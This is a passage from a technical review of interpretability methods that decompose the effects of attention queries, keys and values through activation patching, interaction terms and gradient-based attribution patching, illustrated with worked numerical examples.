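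| Difference between the two prompts | Values swapped | Keys swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged throughout | −2.16 nats | +0.56 nats |
| One sentence changed to the other class | +0.10 nats | −0.55 nats |

The swaps with positive numbers move the margin towards the target run's original answer, when the source run should have moved it away. The +0.10 is small, but +0.56 is a quarter of the size of the value effect in the same row. This may be because a label token's key also contains information about the label word itself, so exchanging the words shifts attention somewhat. Whatever the cause, a component's effect can have the opposite sign to the total effect, and the effects in a row need not add up to the effect of swapping both components together.

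A key from another sentence might also disturb the model simply because it is foreign. To test this, Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with a different one of the same class and length. This moved the margin by only 0.08 nats, and no swap from that run moved it by more than 0.06. The change of −2.35 nats for a sentence of the other class can therefore hardly be due to foreignness. Wang and colleagues' key swaps lack this control.

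Gao and Gao interpret the result as a key-value memory inside the prompt. About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 attend from each label token back to its sentence and write the sentence's class into the label token's residual stream. Later heads build the label's key from this class information, while the value holds the label's identity. At the final arrow, about ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call *readers*, compare the test sentence's class with these keys and copy the labels whose keys match.

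The evidence that keys carry the sentence's class is weaker in Llama. Changing the sentence moved the margin by only −0.23 nats, and Gao and Gao swapped keys and values together, one group of layers at a time. Swapping layers 7 to 13 moved the margin by −0.15 nats, as did swapping layers 14 to 20. Swapping the layers before and after these moved it by −0.02 and −0.04. The four effects add up to −0.36, a larger shift than the total, probably because information that enters in one group of layers passes through the next, so both swaps count it. The experiment shows at what depth the class matters, but the claim about keys rests mainly on the other results.

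### Changing the test input

The remaining component, the query, matters when the examples stay fixed and only the test sentence changes. In Qwen, replacing the test sentence with one of the other class moved the margin by −1.33 nats. Gao and Gao copied the final-arrow outputs of two heads, in layers 22 and 23, from the changed run. This moved the margin by −0.53 nats, 40% of the full change, while copying random pairs of heads from the same layers moved it by less than 0.05.

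They then repeated the swap but held the queries of later heads at their original values. Fixing the queries in layers 24 to 29 shrank the effect from −0.53 to −0.14 nats, and fixing those in layers 24 to 35 shrank it to −0.04. So these two heads affect the answer almost entirely by changing later heads' queries. The test does not swap those queries directly, and it traces only the part of the effect that starts in the two heads. The effect is more spread out in the other models. No pair of heads in SmolLM3 carries 40% of it, and in Llama it extends over layers 10 to 27.

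Within a single model, the value contributes most when the labels change, the key when an example's sentence changes, and the query when the test sentence changes, though this last result covers only the part that Gao and Gao traced. These results are consistent. Swapping labels doesn't change the class of any sentence, so the way the test sentence matches the examples should change little. A new test sentence cannot change any example's key or value, because it comes after them.

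### Does a change of labels act through attention?

In an earlier study of the same kind of prompt, *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) reached a different conclusion about labels. They tested Llama-7B and GPT-J on five sentence-classification datasets, with two "foo" and two "bar" examples per prompt. To find important heads, they set each head's parameters to zero and also computed how much each head directly raises the probability of the predicted label. In each model they found six heads that promote "foo" and six that promote "bar".

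Removing the heads that promote a label reduced accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4% on prompts whose answer was that label, averaged over both labels and both models. Much of this drop was a shift in preference toward the other label. Without its six "foo" heads, Llama got almost every prompt wrong when the answer was "foo", but its accuracy rose from 89.0% to 99.2% when the answer was "bar".

Yu and Ananiadou then compared prompts with the labels in the order bar, bar, foo, foo with prompts in the order foo, foo, bar, bar. The last two sentences have the same class as the test sentence, so the right answer changes from "foo" to "bar". In Llama, the "foo" heads' attention to "foo" labels fell by 21.8%, and the "bar" heads' attention to "bar" labels rose by 91.4%. In GPT-J, the changes were −43.0% and +86.0%. How strongly the values favoured one label, before weighting by attention, did not change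 in a way that matched the shift in the answer. Yu and Ananiadou inferred that the change in attention was the main cause of the shift.

Yu and Ananiadou offer their claim about attention as a hypothesis, and their causal evidence does not establish it. Zeroing a head removes the effects of its attention weights and values together, so it shows only that the head matters. The claim about attention comes from comparing measurements in two ordinary runs, and they did not replace the attention weights while keeping the values in either run. They later removed the contribution of position from the attention scores, which made accuracy less sensitive to the order of the examples, but that experiment concerns the bias towards recent examples, not the change of labels.

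Another difference is that Yu and Ananiadou track each label word, while a swap matches the prompts by position. The two "foo" labels belong to the last two examples in one prompt and to the first two in the other. Rearranged by position, their averages imply that Llama's "bar" heads gave the last two examples about 0.37 of their attention in both prompts. The labels at those positions did change, so a position-by-position swap would attribute the change in these heads mostly to values. In the "foo" heads, however, attention to the last two examples fell from 0.74 to about 0.11, because it largely moved with the word "foo" to its new place. In GPT-J, attention by position changed in both groups of heads. The measurements are therefore consistent with contributions from both routing and values, in proportions that vary from head to head.

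### Swapping the attention pattern or the output

One test copies a head's attention weights from one run into another but keeps the second run's own values. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) ran this test in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* on looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times in a row. In one of their tasks, the input lists which node follows each node in a ten-node graph, and the model has to find where a walk of a given length ends.

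They chose pairs of runs in which copying the attention pattern and copying the head's whole output should lead to different answers. Suppose that the walk in the source run has reached node C, and that the source's graph leads from C to D. In the target run, the walk has reached A. The target's graph leads from A to B, and from C to E. If the target run receives the source's attention pattern, the head should look up C in the target's own graph, and the model should answer E. If the target run receives the head's output, which already contains what the source found at C, the model should answer D. In symbols, the head computes

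$$\alpha_{\text{source}} V_{\text{target}} \;\rightarrow\; \text{E}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{source}} V_{\text{source}} \;\rightarrow\; \text{D},$$

where $\alpha$ stands for the attention weights and $V$ for the values.

Swapping one selected head's pattern led to E in 77.8% of cases, and swapping its output led to D in 80.9%. Wu and colleagues then lightly fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, to read sentences about people passing letters to one another and say who holds a letter after a given number of transfers. Swapping the patterns of sixteen heads gave the predicted answer in 71.1% of 256 cases, and swapping their outputs gave it in 93.8%.

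Both swaps change the answer, so recording only whether the target run kept its original answer would not distinguish them. The new answer shows whether the source supplied the position to attend to or the content read from it. The average indirect effect, which Todd and colleagues compute from a head's whole output, does not make this distinction either. However, the tasks of Wu and colleagues follow rules stated in the input, and copying an attention pattern does not separate the contributions of queries and keys.

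In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained two small linear layers with the rest of the model frozen, one to make the next loop advance the walk by one step and the other to make it advance by two. They then ran the model with each layer on the same graph. Copying the attention patterns from the two-step run into the one-step run raised the frequency of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%, and the reverse swap raised that of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. In Ouro, they compared runs with and without such a trained layer on the same text. Copying the patterns from the run with the layer into the run without it gave 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 when using the layer itself. Copying only the values gave no correct answers.

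Values are very unlikely to have carried the difference between these runs, because both contained the same facts and differed in which fact the model had to read next. The three graph models were also a favourable choice, since Wu and colleagues chose them because they showed both one-step and two-step progress.

### Effects that bypass the attention weights

Swapping a whole residual vector can change every later query, key and value that depends on it. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measured how much of the swap's effect runs through attention weights in six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, on tasks such as subject-verb agreement and sentiment. They replaced the residual vector at the end of one part of a sentence, at one layer, and then repeated the swap with all later attention weights frozen as they were in the target run. Summed over 18,221 combinations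 of layer and sentence part, the effect with frozen weights was 0.90 of the effect with free weights, so most of it reached the answer through values, MLP layers and the residual stream.

This total does not apply directly to few-shot prompts. Some of the swaps are at the last token, where a change can reach the output without any attention. When Gandikota and colleagues swapped head outputs in the panel task, almost the whole effect depended on later queries, as it did for Gao and Gao's two heads. The share that runs through attention weights depends on both the change and where the experimenter makes it.

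It also depends on how much of the vector the experimenter copies. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared whole-vector swaps with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a single direction so that copying the state along it produces the source's answer. Freezing attention removed 0.39 of the summed effect of the learned directions, against 0.10 for whole vectors. The reason is geometric. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' residual vectors at a token, and let $a$ be the direction in which that token's attention score at some later head rises fastest. To first order, the whole swap changes the score by $a \cdot \Delta$, while a swap along a unit vector $d$ changes it by

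$$(a \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

Suppose the two runs differ by $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and the head's score depends on the state through $a = (0, 1)$. This difference does not change the score, since $a \cdot \Delta = 0$. Yet a swap along the diagonal, $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, changes it by $0.707 \times 0.707 = 0.5$, because the swap moves the state partly along $a$, where the two runs do not differ. A training procedure that rewards a large effect can find such a diagonal, and the swap then changes the routing even though the actual difference between the two prompts does not.

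### Changed answers and changes in performance

Most of the contrasts above change which answer is correct but leave the model about equally good at finding it. After "foo" and "bar" trade places, the model prefers the new correct label instead of the old one. The 86% for values is therefore a share of the change in answer, not of what the model gains from its examples. Sen Sharma and colleagues likewise report scores only for prompts that the model answers correctly without a swap. To measure a component's contribution to performance, an experimenter needs to compare two runs, one of which performs worse.

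Gao and Gao make one such comparison, using prompts with four examples in which either two labels appear twice each or all four labels are different. When no label repeats, Qwen answers with one of the labels on only 10% of the prompts. Its readers attend to the matching labels when labels repeat, but direct most of their attention to an attention sink at the first token when none do.

The residual vectors at the final arrow differ between the two prompts along a consistent direction, which indicates whether any label has repeated. Heads in layers 20 to 23 collect this information from the label tokens. Swapping these heads' values between the prompts transferred 93 to 100% of the difference along that direction, while swapping their keys transferred 3 to 10%. The heads spread their attention evenly over the labels anyway, so where they attend contributes little.

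Above these layers, the signal acts partly through queries. In prompts without repeated labels, Gao and Gao disabled the early heads that detect repeats and added the signal by hand at the final arrow. This raised the margin to 0.58 nats above normal, of which 0.15 came from disabling the detectors. When they removed the signal only from the queries of twenty readers, the margin was 0.43 nats above normal. With twice as much signal, the two margins were 0.90 and 0.61 nats above normal, and removing a random direction from the same queries made no difference. These queries account for between a quarter and two fifths of the effect, depending on whether the 0.15 nats are counted. The same difference between two prompts passes through values in one set of heads and partly through queries in the heads above them.

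## Why one component has several marginal effects

One way to measure what each component contributes to the difference between the baseline run and the full run is to swap one component at a time and record the change. The size of that change usually depends on which run the other components come from.

Let $F(r, v)$ be the performance of a run, where $r$ is 1 if the routing comes from the full run and 0 if it comes from the baseline run, and $v$ is defined the same way for the values. Wang and colleagues use nearly the same notation for the injection accuracy of their function vectors. The small head has $F(0,0) = 2$, $F(1,0) = 3.2$, $F(0,1) = 5$ and $F(1,1) = 8$, so its *joint gain* is $F(1,1) - F(0,0) = 8 - 2 = 6$.

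A *marginal effect* is the change in performance when the experimenter swaps one component and leaves the others alone. Routing has two of them:

$$F(1,0) - F(0,0) = 1.2, \qquad F(1,1) - F(0,1) = 3$$

Values also have two:

$$F(0,1) - F(0,0) = 3, \qquad F(1,1) - F(1,0) = 4.8$$

The experimenter *adds* a component by copying it from the full run into the baseline run, and *removes* it by copying the baseline version into the full run. For removal, the table gives the size of the loss:

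| Component | Added to the baseline run | Removed from the full run |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 1.2 | 3 |
| Values | 3 | 4.8 |
| Sum | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Sum as a share of the joint gain | 70% | 130% |

Every number here follows exactly from the softmax, so there is no measurement error. This head has no other component that could explain the missing 30%, though an experimenter who only added components might look for one.

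### The three terms of a weighted sum

The sums miss 100% because the head multiplies weights by values. Let $a_j$ and $v_j$ be the weight and value of token $j$ in the baseline run, and let $\Delta a_j$ and $\Delta v_j$ be the changes from the baseline run to the full run. Multiplying out gives

$$\sum_j (a_j + \Delta a_j)(v_j + \Delta v_j) - \sum_j a_j v_j = \sum_j \Delta a_j\, v_j + \sum_j a_j\, \Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta a_j\, \Delta v_j$$

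In the small head, the first example's value is always 0, so only the second example contributes to the output. Its weight rises by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, and its value rises by 6, from 4 to 10. The three terms are 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, 0.5 × 6 = 3 and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, which add up to 6.

The output equals the area of a rectangle whose width is the weight and whose height is the value. The rectangle grows from 0.5 by 4 to 0.8 by 10, which adds a strip on the side (area 1.2), a strip on top (3) and a corner (1.8). Adding one component alone produces only its strip, since the corner needs both changes. Removing one component takes away its strip and the corner, so summing the two removal effects counts the corner twice. The corner is the *interaction effect* of routing and values in this head.

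The third term is zero if attention shifts only between tokens whose values stay the same. Because attention weights sum to one, it is also zero if every value changes by the same amount. In either case, measuring a component's effect by adding it gives the same result as measuring it by removing it.

Demographers and economists have used this algebra for decades. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa decomposed the difference between two populations' death rates. A population's overall death rate is the sum, over age groups, of each group's share of the population times its death rate. The shares correspond to attention weights, which also sum to one, and the group death rates correspond to values. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition (1973) does the same for wage gaps, with workers' characteristics in place of the shares and the pay each characteristic earns in place of the death rates. The economist has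 to choose which group's pay rates to use when valuing the difference in characteristics, and the result depends on that choice, just as a component's marginal effect depends on whether it is measured by adding or removing the component.

The identity is exact for a single head whose output is the measure of performance. In a whole model, later layers and the metric transform that output, which can create further differences between the marginal effects.

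### Splitting routing into a query and keys

Routing is itself a product, since scores come from multiplying a query by keys. In the small head the query goes from 0 to 1 and the difference between the keys goes from 0 to 1.386. Taking the query and keys from either run gives these outputs:

| Query | Keys | Output with baseline values | Output with full values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 2 | 5 |
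| Full | Baseline | 2 | 5 |
| Baseline | Full | 2 | 5 |
| Full | Full | 3.2 | 8 |

With the baseline values held fixed, adding only the query or only the keys has no effect, because a query of 1 gives equal keys equal scores and a query of 0 gives every key a score of 0. Once both are in place, removing either one loses the whole routing gain of 1.2. The two components' effects therefore sum to 0% of the gain when each is measured by adding it alone, and to 200% when each is measured by removing it.

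With three components, each has four marginal effects, one for each combination of the other two. The query's marginal effects are 0, 0, 1.2 and 3, and the values' are 3, 3, 3 and 4.8. With $n$ components, each has up to $2^{n-1}$ different marginal effects.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe the same double counting in gradients. Suppose an input of 3 is multiplied by 4 to give a query of 12 and by 5 to give a key of 15. Their product, the score, is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the score by 180, but the gradient predicts a fall of 360. It adds the effect of removing the query with the key still at 15 to the effect of removing the key with the query still at 12, and each of these removal effects is the whole 180. Edin and colleagues halve the gradient at such products, but acknowledge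 that this is too coarse when the change affects the query and the key unequally.

In a different head, either change can be enough. Suppose that the score gap is the query times the difference between the keys, minus 6, because another entry in the vectors, the same in both runs, favours the first example. In the baseline run the query and the key difference are both 2, so the gap is 2 × 2 − 6 = −2. In the full run they are both 5. The values stay at 0 and 4:

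| Query | Key difference | Score gap | Weight on second example | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.98 | 3.93 |
| 5 | 5 | 19 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Adding either component alone achieves 98% of the gain, and removing either one loses only 2%. The operation is still a product of query and keys followed by a softmax, but one new component now pushes the weight close to its maximum, so adding the second improves it very little.

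Two keys can compensate for each other in the same way. In an example from Edin and colleagues, a head has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing the first token's score makes the softmax move its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Suppressing only the second token's score also leaves the output at 1, but suppressing both changes it. Edin and colleagues call this *attention self-repair*. They searched for it among the most important 1% of attention weights, counting a case when a token had at least two substantial weights and the output depended about equally on each. Every input they examined contained such cases, on average 65 to 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset.

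The examples in a few-shot prompt all demonstrate the same task, so several of them seem likely to have similar values. If they do, removing one example's key may change little, even in a head that depends heavily on the examples' keys.

### What adding and removing can establish

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) treats the full run as clean and the baseline run as corrupted, so it calls adding a component *denoising* and removing one *noising*. Adding tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the model's behaviour, and removing tests whether it is necessary to maintain that behaviour. The paper illustrates the difference with two components, A and B, that feed into a third, C.

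If C works only when both A and B do (an AND gate), adding just one of them to the corrupted run has no effect because the other is still corrupted, but removing either one from the clean run breaks C. If C works when at least one of them does (an OR gate), adding either one restores C, but removing either one has no effect because the other is enough. An experimenter who only adds components will therefore miss A and B in the AND gate, and one who only removes them will miss both in the OR gate. The query and keys of the small head form an AND gate, and those of the head with the fixed preference come very close to an OR gate.

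Attention heads in GPT-2 show both patterns. In a well-studied task, the model should continue a text such as "Anna and Tom went out. Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Some heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. If they are disabled, backup heads take over. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) find in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that removing a backup head alone has little effect, because the name movers are still working. Adding one head at a time misses different heads, such as those that detect a repeated name. Adding one of these alone does almost nothing, because its signal helps only if other heads can use it.

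Backup is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which later components made up for about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed. Removing that component would show only the remaining 30%, which is often large enough to detect but understates the component's contribution by more than a factor of three.

How much the direction matters depends on the two prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of adding them and again by the effect of removing them. On subject-verb agreement, where the prompts in a pair differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the task with the two names, it was 0.919 when the second prompt only swapped the names and 0.509 when the second prompt differed more. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation for the more different prompts was only 0.15,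 so the two rankings were only weakly related. The two directions may disagree even when the text is identical, because the cut in Wang and colleagues' uncontextualized run can change activations in every layer.

Adding a component is the right way to test what it would achieve by itself, with everything else as it was in the baseline run. This is useful, for example, for repairing a failing prompt with one change. Removing a component is the right way to test whether the working model depends on it. Neither test measures what fraction of the joint gain is due to the component.

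In a model with many layers, a component can also be *sufficient* to restore an answer while still depending on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and promotes "Prize". Removing components shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary. But adding the neuron's output alone restores the answer, because the model computed that output in a run where the head was working. Similarly, if adding a query from a high layer restores performance, the cause may be keys or values in lower layers.

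Results showing that components are sufficient for a behaviour are easily misdescribed as showing that they are necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to calling a set of components "the mechanism" just because swapping it changed the model's behaviour on average. Other components might produce the same change, and the model might have behaved the same way without this set. Necessity is a claim about a particular input, so it also requires deciding what to hold fixed when the component is removed. An experimenter can at least rerun a language model on the same prompt without the component, whereas a doctor asking whether a drug cured a patient cannot observe the same illness without the drug.

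Testing in both directions covers every marginal effect when there are two components, but not when there are three. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever at least two of three components come from the full run. Adding any one of them to the baseline run has no effect, and neither does removing any one from the full run, because two are left. All three look irrelevant in both tests, although together they account for the entire gain. Something like this could happen with three informative examples if the model needs any two of them to identify the task.

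### The metric can turn one pattern into another

So far, the head's output has served as the measure of performance. Suppose instead that the model gives the right answer only if the output reaches some threshold. The small head's four outputs are 2, 3.2, 5 and 8, and the pattern depends on where the threshold lies:

| Threshold | Baseline (2) | Routing added (3.2) | Values added (5) | Full (8) | Pattern |
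|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Either is enough |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Only values matter |
| 6 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Both are needed |

The head is the same in all three rows, so an AND or OR pattern in accuracy doesn't show that the components combine that way inside the model. Averaging accuracy over many prompts with different thresholds smooths the effect of the thresholds but doesn't remove it. This applies to injection accuracy too, since each prompt counts as either right or wrong.

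Measuring effects in probabilities causes a milder version of the problem. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting level. They prefer the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, because components mostly add fixed amounts to it. Using the logit difference removes the distortion due to the metric, but the head still multiplies attention weights by values.

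### Estimating marginal effects from gradients

Each swap requires its own run of the model, and a model has a great many components to swap. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects with a method called *attribution patching*. For a query, key or value $x$, the estimate is

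$$\hat{\Delta} = \left(x^{\text{source}} - x^{\text{target}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}$$

The gradient $\partial F / \partial x$ is the rate at which performance changes with $x$ in the target run. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give estimates for every component at once. The method estimates the effects of adding components if the target is the baseline run, and of removing them if the target is the full run, the case Kramár and colleagues study.

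The method assumes that performance changes at a constant rate from the old vector to the new one. Within a head this is true for values, because the output is linear in them when the weights are fixed. For queries and keys it can be badly wrong. A head with a query of 1, keys that differ by 8, and values of 0 and 10, for instance, gives the second example a weight of 0.9997 and outputs almost exactly 10. Replacing the query with 0 equalises the weights and lowers the output to 5. But the softmax is nearly flat at a weight of 0.9997, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.03 and makes the query look irrelevant.

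The formula that Edin and colleagues derive for the gradient with respect to a score shows when this happens. Let $g_k$ be the rate at which performance changes with the attention weight on token $k$. Then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = a_j \sum_{k \neq j} a_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

The gradient is small if token $j$ gets almost no attention, because $a_j$ is then near zero. It is also small if token $j$ gets almost all the attention, because every other $a_k$ is then near zero. Both of these cases are *saturation*. The gradient is also small under self-repair, where the other tokens with substantial weights have the same effect on performance as token $j$, so the differences $g_j - g_k$ vanish.

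Saturation can also make the gradient understate the effect of adding a key. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. A new key that raises the score by this much raises the weight to about 0.5, while the gradient predicts an increase of 0.007.

### Recomputing the attention weights

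Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated each head's query, key, value and output as separate components and compared the estimated effect of swapping each one with the actual effect. In one test, they swapped activations from a prompt about Beijing into a prompt asking for Barcelona's country. Attribution patching ranked many important components far too low, especially keys and queries. Swapping many of these components changed an attention weight a great deal, which suggests saturation.

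Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax for queries and keys and uses the gradient only from there on. To estimate the effect of a new query, it combines that query with the target run's keys, computes the resulting attention weights, and multiplies each change in weight by the gradient with respect to that weight:

$$\hat{\Delta}_q = \sum_j \left(a_j^{\text{new}} - a_j^{\text{target}}\right) \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}$$

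For the head whose query is 1, the recomputed weight on the second example is 0.5, a drop of 0.4997. The gradient with respect to the weight is 10, so the estimated loss is 5.0, which is correct.

A key takes more work because every later token can read it. The estimate has to add up the changes for all of those tokens' queries, and recomputing a full softmax for each pair of key and query would be slow on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues avoid this with a shortcut. If a new key changes the score of token $t$ by $\Delta s_t$, the new weight on that token follows directly from the old one:

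$$\log \frac{a_t^{\text{new}}}{1 - a_t^{\text{new}}} = \log \frac{a_t}{1 - a_t} + \Delta s_t$$

The weights on all other tokens shrink or grow by the same factor, so no further softmax is needed. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model. In the Barcelona case, this correction accounted for most of the improvement over plain attribution patching.

The correction does not help with errors that arise after the attention weights, where the estimate still treats the rest of the model as linear. One such error occurs when a component has a positive effect by one route and a negative effect by another, and the two nearly cancel. A small error in either can then make the estimated total far too small. The second part of AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the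 resulting estimates. This recovers some of the missed components but loses the sign of the effect.

The size of an estimate from AtP\* is also less certain than its rank. Kramár and colleagues used the estimates to decide which components to test first with real swaps, but did not check how closely the estimated sizes match the true ones. Their results support using AtP\* to find important queries and keys, but not to calculate how much of a joint gain each one explains.

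Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that correcting the nonlinearity next to a component misses most of the error. For neurons in three model families, the curvature of performance through the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. These results give reason to expect further errors in AtP\*, but they don't measure those errors for queries and keys, whose own nonlinearity is the softmax. Zhang and Wang also left AtP\* out of their comparison of error rates.

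Their remedy adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which takes one more backward pass. On the task with the two names in GPT-2, this reduced the error for the five most important components from 18% to 12% of the range of true effects. Splitting the swap into five small steps reduced it to 3%. In Pythia-410M, where the activations of the two prompts lie further apart, the second-order term overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps reduced it to 18%. Another approach takes less compute and uses a few real swaps. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a few components cause most of the error and that each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. They measure those few components exactly and use the results to correct the other estimates.

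A more accurate estimate of a single swap still misses components that back each other up. In the head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, recomputing the softmax for one changed key correctly gives an effect of zero. Edin and colleagues therefore aim to estimate the effect of changing several scores at once. When computing gradients, they flatten the softmax so that tokens with other values also get substantial weight and the differences in the formula no longer cancel. The result is closer than the ordinary gradient to the effect of suppressing the two largest scores together. The method assumes that whatever changes one of the scores would change the others too. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive because some changes to a prompt would affect only one score.

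## Interaction effects and how to read them

The interaction effect of routing and values in the small head is the gap between what a component is worth when removed and when added: 3 − 1.2 for routing and 4.8 − 3 for values. Both gaps are 1.8 because they come from the same four runs:

$$I = F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0) = 8 - 3.2 - 5 + 2 = 1.8$$

So $I$ is how much swapping the values changes the effect of routing, which equals how much swapping the routing changes the effect of values.

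Because $I$ combines four measurements, it is noisier than a marginal effect. If each run's average has an independent standard error of $s$, a marginal effect has a standard error of about $1.4s$ and the interaction has one of $2s$. Using the same prompts in all four runs reduces this noise because much of the variation between prompts cancels. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza et al., 2026) proves that sharing random draws across runs reduces the variance whenever the covariances between runs that differ in one component add up to more than those between runs that differ in two.

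### Three components and eight runs

If the query, keys and values can each come from either run, there are eight runs, $F(q,k,v)$. The interaction of the query and keys, with the values from the baseline run, is

$$I_{qk} = F(1,1,0) - F(1,0,0) - F(0,1,0) + F(0,0,0)$$

and the other two pairs work the same way. The three-way term is the amount by which this interaction changes when the values come from the full run instead:

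$$I_{qkv} = \big[F(1,1,1) - F(1,0,1) - F(0,1,1) + F(0,0,1)\big] - I_{qk}$$

For the small head, the bracket is 8 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 3 and $I_{qk}$ is 3.2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 1.2, so the three-way term is 1.8. The joint gain splits up as follows:

| Term | Size |
|---|---|
| Query alone | 0 |
| Keys alone | 0 |
| Values alone | 3 |
| Query and keys | 1.2 |
| Query and values | 0 |
| Keys and values | 0 |
| All three | 1.8 |
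| Joint gain | 6 |

The new query and keys together move attention to the second example. This shift has an effect of 1.2 with the old values and an additional 1.8 with the new ones. Looking only at pairs would suggest that the values interact with neither the query nor the keys, although they interact with the two together. If the experimenter treats the query and keys as one component, the 1.2 counts as a marginal effect of routing, and only the 1.8 counts as interaction. The amount of interaction therefore depends on how finely the experimenter divides the head.

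Aghilar and colleagues give an example with only a three-way interaction. The output is 1 if an odd number of three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Replacing any one input with a random bit makes the output average 1/2, whatever the other two are. If all three are replaced, restoring one or two of them has no effect on this average until the third is also restored. Some interaction scores correctly give each pair zero, so they miss the effect if they are calculated only for single inputs and pairs. Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, spread the three-way effect over the pairs as scores of +1/4 or −1/4, which wrongly suggests that two inputs can interact without the third.

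A pair's interaction can also change sign depending on the other components. In the earlier example of a model that needs any two of three components, two components have an interaction of +1 when the third comes from the baseline run, because both are then needed, and −1 when the third comes from the full run, because either is then enough. These values average to zero, so Aghilar and colleagues keep the largest positive and largest negative values over all settings of the other components separately.

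### One partner or the rest of the model

The difference between the effect of adding a component and the effect of removing it measures its interaction with everything else that differs between the runs. For the small head's query, adding has an effect of 0 and removing has an effect of 3, so the interaction is 3. This is the sum of all terms in the table that involve the query and at least one other component: 1.2 with the keys, 0 with the values and 1.8 with both.

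The comparison needs only four runs, however many other components there are. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity for a chosen set of heads. It shows that removing the set changes a head's effect by exactly the sum of that head's interactions, of every order, with the members of the set. Such a total does not identify which components are interacting. A total interaction of 3 for the query could involve the keys, the values, or another head the experimenter has not considered.

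### Pure and natural effects

Epidemiologists met this problem when they tried to divide the effect of a treatment. Suppose that giving up smoking reduces heart attacks, partly by lowering blood pressure. Holding blood pressure constant isolates the part of the effect that does not pass through it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) explains that holding a variable constant cannot isolate the part that passes through blood pressure. Pearl instead leaves the treatment at its baseline and gives the intermediate variable, the *mediator*, the value it would have had under treatment. In this example, a person keeps smoking but has the blood pressure they would have if they had stopped. Adding a component to a model's baseline run does the same thing.

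The names are confusing. Robins and Greenland had called effects with the other path held at its baseline "pure" in 1992, and Pearl renamed them "natural". VanderWeele (2013) kept "pure indirect effect" for Pearl's quantity and used "natural indirect effect" for the one measured with the treatment in place. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele, so in their study adding a component measures its pure indirect effect and removing it measures its natural indirect effect. They prove that

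$$\text{natural effect} = \text{pure effect} + \text{interaction}$$

where the interaction is between the component and everything that bypasses it. For the small head's routing, this is 3 = 1.2 + 1.8. The proof only needs the four runs: subtracting the effect of adding from the effect of removing leaves $I$.

The residual stream carries information past every component in a transformer, including each attention head, and other heads in the same layer write to the same stream. Studies usually rank heads by removing them, so their scores include the interaction between the removed head and these other paths. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers had assumed they were measuring the pure effect, which excludes this interaction.

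The pure effects may all be zero. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie about a drug that activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the drug's whole benefit is interaction. The same is true of the small head's query and keys when the values stay at baseline.

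### When the interaction is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show what limits the size of the interaction. Let $\Psi(z)$ be performance as a function of the residual vector $z$ to which a component writes. Going from the baseline run to the full run changes the component's output by $\delta_M$ and the bypass by $\delta_B$. The four runs then correspond to the corners of a parallelogram, $z'$, $z' + \delta_M$, $z' + \delta_B$ and $z' + \delta_M + \delta_B$. If $\Psi$ is linear across it, apart from a constant, the two effects add and the interaction is zero. Otherwise

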